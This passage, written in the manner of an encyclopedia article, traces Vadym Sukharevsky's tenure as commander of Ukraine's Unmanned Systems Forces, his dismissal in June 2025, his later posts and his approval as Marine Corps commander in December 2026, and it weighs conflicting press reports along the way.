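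Long War Journal raised a more practical concern in June 2024. Good commanders and pilots were scarce, and a new branch that drew a fifth of its people from existing units could weaken those units. Sukharevsky had already said that he would select people carefully and keep the damage "minimal". There is no count of how many he took, so it is impossible to tell whether he kept his word.

The most public dispute was over his chief of staff, Roman Hladkyi, a naval officer whose appointment the Armed Forces announced in the summer of 2024. DeepState, a Ukrainian project that maps the war, said Hladkyi was suspected of treason, espionage and corruption. It also said his wife had Russian citizenship and his daughter had competed for Russia in sport. The military rejected the allegations. Oliynyk (2024), in *Ukraine's Commander-in-Chief orders additional vetting of Unmanned Systems Forces chief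 of staff*, reported that Hladkyi had sued the SBU in 2020 for taking away his access to state secrets. The SBU said it had not checked him before this appointment because the law did not require it.

Syrskyi suspended Hladkyi on 3 September and asked the SBU for a new check. *Controversial head of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces is dismissed* (Romanenko, 2024) reports that the Defence Ministry later said Hladkyi could not stay in the post after the check and had lost it on 14 October. The ministry did not make the findings public. Colonel Oleksii Halabuda, a former commander of the 28th Brigade, replaced Hladkyi.

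Sukharevsky may have had little to do with the choice. Komersant Ukrainian's *Scandal with the appointment* (2024) reports DeepState's statement that he had opposed it. This claim has a single source, but it fits what unnamed soldiers told Suspilne, that his relations with Syrskyi were tense from the start. They said Zelensky, not Syrskyi, had chosen Sukharevsky to lead the branch.

Criticism of the branch's fighting was mostly implied. Its leaders did not control the five Drone Line units, which OSW ranks as the most effective. When Brovdi took over in June 2025, he announced a full audit of the USF's staffing to look for ineffective crews and "ghost personnel". This suggests that he expected to find waste, but his plans are weak evidence of how the branch had performed under Sukharevsky.

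### Was it the first in the world?

The Ukrainian military said in June 2024 that the USF would be the first branch anywhere to use unmanned systems in combat in the air, on land and at sea. The USF was new in being a separate branch for all three kinds of drone. Other countries had operated drone squadrons within their air forces for many years, so Janes's shorter version of the claim, that the USF was the world's first unmanned force, is wrong if taken literally.

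In that narrower sense the claim is probably true. None of the analysts who describe the USF names an earlier counterpart, though none compares it systematically with other armed forces. According to Babel's *The UAV Forces were officially launched in Ukraine*, Sukharevsky said at the launch that several countries were following Ukraine's example with their own unmanned units. Russia followed with a separate drone branch. The Institute for the Study of War reported in 2024 that Vladimir Putin had announced plans for it, and Espreso's *Russia's systematic drone overhaul poses new threat that Ukraine must counter* (2025) dates the announcement of its creation to 12 November 2025, some 17 months after Ukraine presented the USF.

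## Replacement in June 2025 and the posts that followed

Sukharevsky lost command of the USF on 3 June 2025, a week before the first anniversary of his appointment. Reports that he would leave had first appeared in April.

### The April reports and the denial

Militarnyi's *Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces Sukharevsky is to be dismissed* cited unnamed sources in political and military circles, who said that Sukharevsky's dismissal had been under discussion for several months and that he might receive one of the new army corps. The full headline presents the corps as settled, but the text says only that he may get one and does not name it. Balachuk and Strashkulych (2025), in *Commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces may be dismissed*, relayed the story for Ukrainska Pravda on the morning of 10 April, so Militarnyi's report came out that day or shortly before.

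The General Staff answered on Telegram that it had considered several officers with combat experience to lead the new corps, including Sukharevsky, but that reports of his "alleged transfer" were not true and he was still doing his job. Ukrainian News' *AFU General Staff denies transfer of Unmanned Systems Forces Commander Sukharevskyi* gives the full text, while UNN's *Not true* leaves out the part about his candidacy. Neither article shows a date, but a 23 April copy of dev.ua's *The General Staff of the Armed Forces of Ukraine denied reports* includes the denial, so it was issued between 10 and 23 April 2025.

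The General Staff's denial was narrower than some of the coverage suggested. Censor.NET's *Information about Sukharevskyi's reassignment to another position within Armed Forces* ran it under a line saying that Sukharevsky would not be dismissed, which the General Staff had not promised. The statement confirmed that he had been a candidate to command a corps and did not address whether the leadership had discussed removing him. Militarnyi's sources were right about the dismissal, which came less than two months later, but he did not get command of a corps.

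### The changes of 3 June 2025

Zelensky dismissed Sukharevsky by decree on 3 June and that evening announced his successor, Robert Brovdi, whose drone unit Sukharevsky had backed in the 59th Brigade. The unit had since become the 414th Brigade. In reports from that day, the Kyiv Independent calls Brovdi a major, while Ukrainian Military Pages' *President Removes Sukharevskyi from Position as Commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces* (2025) calls him a colonel.

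The change was part of a wider reshuffle, which Petriv, in *Ukraine Appoints New Commanders for Joint Forces, Air Assault*, sets out:

- Mykhailo Drapatyi became commander of the Joint Forces.
- Oleh Apostol, a deputy commander-in-chief, took over the Air Assault Forces.
- Ihor Skybiuk, who had led the Air Assault Forces, became deputy chief of the General Staff.
- Brovdi took over the USF.
- Sukharevsky became deputy commander of Operational Command East.

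Drapatyi had resigned as commander of the Ground Forces two days earlier, after a Russian missile killed at least 12 soldiers at a training camp. Sukharevsky was replaced without such a clear immediate cause.

### Stated reasons and attributed ones

Zelensky said that the appointments of Apostol and Brovdi meant "a greater focus on combat matters" and that the whole army should adopt the experience of its best brigades. Ukrainian Military Pages quotes the remark about combat next to Brovdi's name alone, which can make it sound like a criticism of the USF under Sukharevsky. In Petriv's longer quotation, the remark covers both new commanders, so it is weak evidence of dissatisfaction with Sukharevsky in particular.

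Defence Minister Rustem Umerov gave much the same explanation. In UNN's *Umerov reacted to personnel changes in the army*, he says that Brovdi's experience with one of the best brigades should be extended to the entire command, and that the sole aim of all the day's changes was to strengthen the troops at the front. Neither man said what, if anything, Sukharevsky had done wrong.

Sukharevsky gave his own reason in a farewell post on Facebook, writing that he and "the leadership" now had different visions of the branch's future, so he considered it honest and professional to end his time as commander. He did not say what they disagreed about, or whether "the leadership" meant Syrskyi, Umerov or Zelensky. He said he was proud to have led the USF through its first and hardest year, and listed its innovations, its operations and "a new model of responsible recruitment" among the results. He also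 said he was staying in the Armed Forces.

His wording leaves some doubt about whether he resigned. RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces Commander resigns over 'strategic differences'* says he did, although the statement it quotes does not contain the phrase "strategic differences". The Kyiv Independent writes that Zelensky dismissed him. None of these accounts mentions a resignation letter. Militarnyi's sources said that by April the leadership had been discussing his removal for several months. If so, the decision was probably not his alone, and he may have agreed to go once it was clear that he would lose the post anyway.

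Only unnamed people have linked the dismissal to Syrskyi. Soldiers told Suspilne that relations between the two men had been tense from the start, and people close to both claimed that the two avoided meeting face to face. These accounts are consistent with Sukharevsky's reference to a disagreement with the leadership, and with Syrskyi's personal choice of a new commander for the 59th Brigade in mid-May. However, bad relations do not necessarily mean a dispute over policy, and no named official has confirmed either as the reason for the dismissal. Sukharevsky's own statement supports only a disagreement over the future of the branch.

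### His rank

RBC-Ukraine's report on his departure calls him a brigadier general, one rank above colonel, but this is almost certainly a mistake. The General Staff had called him a colonel in April, the Kyiv Independent did the same when he was dismissed, and his farewell post, as printed by Ukrainian Military Pages, is signed "Colonel Vadym 'Borsuk' Sukharevskyi".

The evidence also suggests that he was not promoted later. 24 Канал updated its biography of him on 4 December 2026 and opens it by calling him a colonel who took charge of the marines that month. Much of the text dates from 2024, but that sentence must be new. Mukachevo.net also called him a colonel in a report that day. None of these accounts mentions a promotion to general.

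### Deputy commander of Operational Command East

Operational Command East includes several army corps, as well as recruitment centres in Donetsk region, according to MilitaryLand. Zelensky said Sukharevsky's "primary task" was to modernise the command. Umerov added only that he would introduce "new approaches and changes". Neither explained what was out of date, what the command should look like afterwards or how long the work should take.

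The post was a clear step down for Sukharevsky, who had run a branch of the Armed Forces and was now second to the head of a regional command. It was probably also a lesser post than command of the corps he had been considered for. MilitaryLand called it a demotion when Serhii Perets later went from commander of the 10th Army Corps to chief of staff of Operational Command East, a post comparable to Sukharevsky's.

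Little is publicly known about what he did there. 24 Канал and Mukachevo.net both name the post in their summaries of his career, but neither mentions a project, a unit or a result from it, or says when he left. There is too little evidence to tell whether he carried out substantial reforms that the command had no reason to publicise in wartime or had little authority to change anything.

It is not fully clear whom Sukharevsky served under. Interfax-Ukraine's *Nikoliuk appointed head of Operational Command East* (16 April 2026), citing sources in the defence forces, reports that Brigadier General Dmytro Bratishko had led the command since 2024. Major General Viktor Nikoliuk, until then commander of the 20th Army Corps, reportedly replaced him. That would make Bratishko Sukharevsky's superior for Sukharevsky's first ten months there. But MilitaryLand's undated article on Perets names Major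 General Eduard Moskaliov as the command's recently appointed head.

In an official text from July 2026, Zelensky referred to Nikoliuk as commander of the "East" operational task force, a name easily confused with that of the regional command. Interfax-Ukraine's sources may have mixed up the two bodies, or Nikoliuk may have led the regional command briefly before Moskaliov took over.

### A new Commander-in-Chief

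Syrskyi lost his own post in July 2026. He had been in conflict with Mykhailo Fedorov, by then the defence minister, whom Zelensky removed first. Protests began on 16 July and drew crowds of several thousand to over 10,000 in Kyiv and other cities, according to Nieczypor's OSW analysis, *Change of commander-in-chief of the Armed Forces of Ukraine* (2026). The protesters wanted Fedorov back and Syrskyi dismissed.

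According to Ukrainian News' *General Staff denies reports of Syrskyi's resignation*, the General Staff said on Monday 20 July that Syrskyi was still performing his duties and that only a presidential decree could remove him. The next evening Zelensky announced that Drapatyi would replace him. The General Staff had also denied Sukharevsky's dismissal in April 2025, soon before it happened. Both denials described the position on the day but were a poor guide to what would happen next.

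Michigan Public's *Ukraine overhauls its military top brass for the fight against Russia* (2026) describes Zelensky as giving in to public pressure. OSW sees a similar motive, since appointing Drapatyi, who was popular with the public and respected in the army, could calm the protests without dividing the military. Zelensky first consulted much of the senior command, and in the President of Ukraine's *I Have Decided That Mykhailo Drapatyi Will Become the New Commander-In-Chief* (2026), he names Apostol, Brovdi and several corps commanders among those he spoke to. He does not name Sukharevsky, although the list ends with "and others".

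In the same address Zelensky thanked Syrskyi for the defence of Kyiv, the Kharkiv offensive and the Kursk operation. He asked Drapatyi and other commanders to prepare an updated defence strategy and the next steps in the army's reorganisation into corps. He also asked them to meet commanders' requests for weapons, drones and equipment.

The change removed the superior with whom Sukharevsky reportedly did not get along. The first reports of a new command for him appeared three months later. The timing suggests a connection, but none of the reports on his appointment mentions one.

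### What Deliatytskyi led

Sukharevsky was to succeed Major General Dmytro Deliatytskyi, who had commanded both the 30th Marine Corps, a combat formation, and the Marine Corps as a whole. MilitaryLand's *COMCORPS* (2025) profiled Deliatytskyi as commander of the 30th Marine Corps in October 2025.

Deliatytskyi gave up command of the 30th Marine Corps in the autumn of 2026. ZAXID.NET's *Командиром 30 корпусу морської піхоти став 33-річний полковник Сергій Шаталов* (2026) reported on 23 September that Drapatyi had signed an order appointing Colonel Serhii Shatalov, the 33-year-old commander of the 37th Marine Brigade, to lead the corps. On 1 October Deliatytskyi said that he was handing over the corps but would remain head of the wider Marine command, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Say Sukharevskyi Will Replace Ukraine Marine Corps Chief* (2026). The dates are compatible because a handover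 can take place some days after the order.

Shatalov was still leading the 30th Marine Corps on 7 November, when Ukrinform reported that Drapatyi had visited its command post and discussed operations with him. Sukharevsky's new job was therefore the wider command that Deliatytskyi had kept.

Mukachevo.net correctly reports that Sukharevsky will replace Deliatytskyi as commander of the marines, but adds that Deliatytskyi had headed the Navy since early October 2026. Deliatytskyi did not command the Navy, the larger service to which the marines belong. The outlet probably misread his statement of 1 October, in which he gave up one marine post and kept another.

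### The October reports

News of the succession came out in late October. EconoTimes summarised three Ukrainian reports just after midnight UTC on 29 October:

- Interfax-Ukraine cited "well-informed sources" who said that Sukharevsky would replace Deliatytskyi.
- Ukrainska Pravda cited an Interfax source and a source of its own in the defence forces, who said that Sukharevsky had already taken up the role.
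- Hromadske, an independent Ukrainian news outlet, cited the television journalist Yuliia Kyriienko and two defence sources.

The reports were not fully independent of one another. Ukrainska Pravda relied partly on Interfax-Ukraine, Hromadske relied partly on Kyriienko, and some of the unnamed sources may have spoken to more than one outlet. None of the three cited an official announcement or an effective date for the change.

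The three outlets also differed on whether the appointment had already happened. Zelensky approved it more than five weeks later, so Ukrainska Pravda's own source was probably premature. Sukharevsky could have been acting in the post in the meantime, but there is no report of this. All three were right about who would get the post, and Interfax-Ukraine's more cautious wording best fits the later announcement.

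### Approval on 4 December 2026

Zelensky announced on social media on 4 December that he had approved Sukharevsky as commander of the Marine Corps. Ukrinform reports that Zelensky had just heard from Drapatyi about the situation at the front, and that the two had discussed which parts of the Armed Forces needed strengthening. The verb Zelensky used, *pohodyv* ("agreed to"), implies that someone else proposed the appointment, most likely Drapatyi, although Zelensky did not say so.

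He set the new commander three tasks: to keep the marines' morale strong, to equip them with more technology and increase their supplies, and to carry out "new active operations" to defend Ukraine and destroy the occupying forces. He gave no targets or deadlines, and did not say where the operations would take place. The second task is closest to Sukharevsky's experience with drones, and the first concerns troops he had served with until early 2022.

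RBC-Ukraine writes in its headline that Sukharevsky "has been appointed", while Mukachevo.net writes that he "will become" commander. Neither report cites a decree or an order, and Zelensky's post contains none. A formal document would normally accompany such a change. The defence minister made Sukharevsky commander of the USF by order in 2024, and the president removed him by decree. Until a document appears, 4 December is the date of the president's approval, and the date Sukharevsky formally took command remains unknown.

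RBC-Ukraine and Mukachevo.net quote only Zelensky, so Sukharevsky's plans for the marines are not yet known. The first change of command reported after the approval came on 6 December, when Regionews.UA's *"Тавр" повернувся до війська та очолив бригаду морської піхоти* (2026) announced that Bohdan Krotevych, former chief of staff of Azov, one of Ukraine's best-known combat units, had returned to service to lead the 42nd Marine Brigade. This was only two days after Zelensky's announcement, so others had probably arranged the move before Sukharevsky could have much influence over it.
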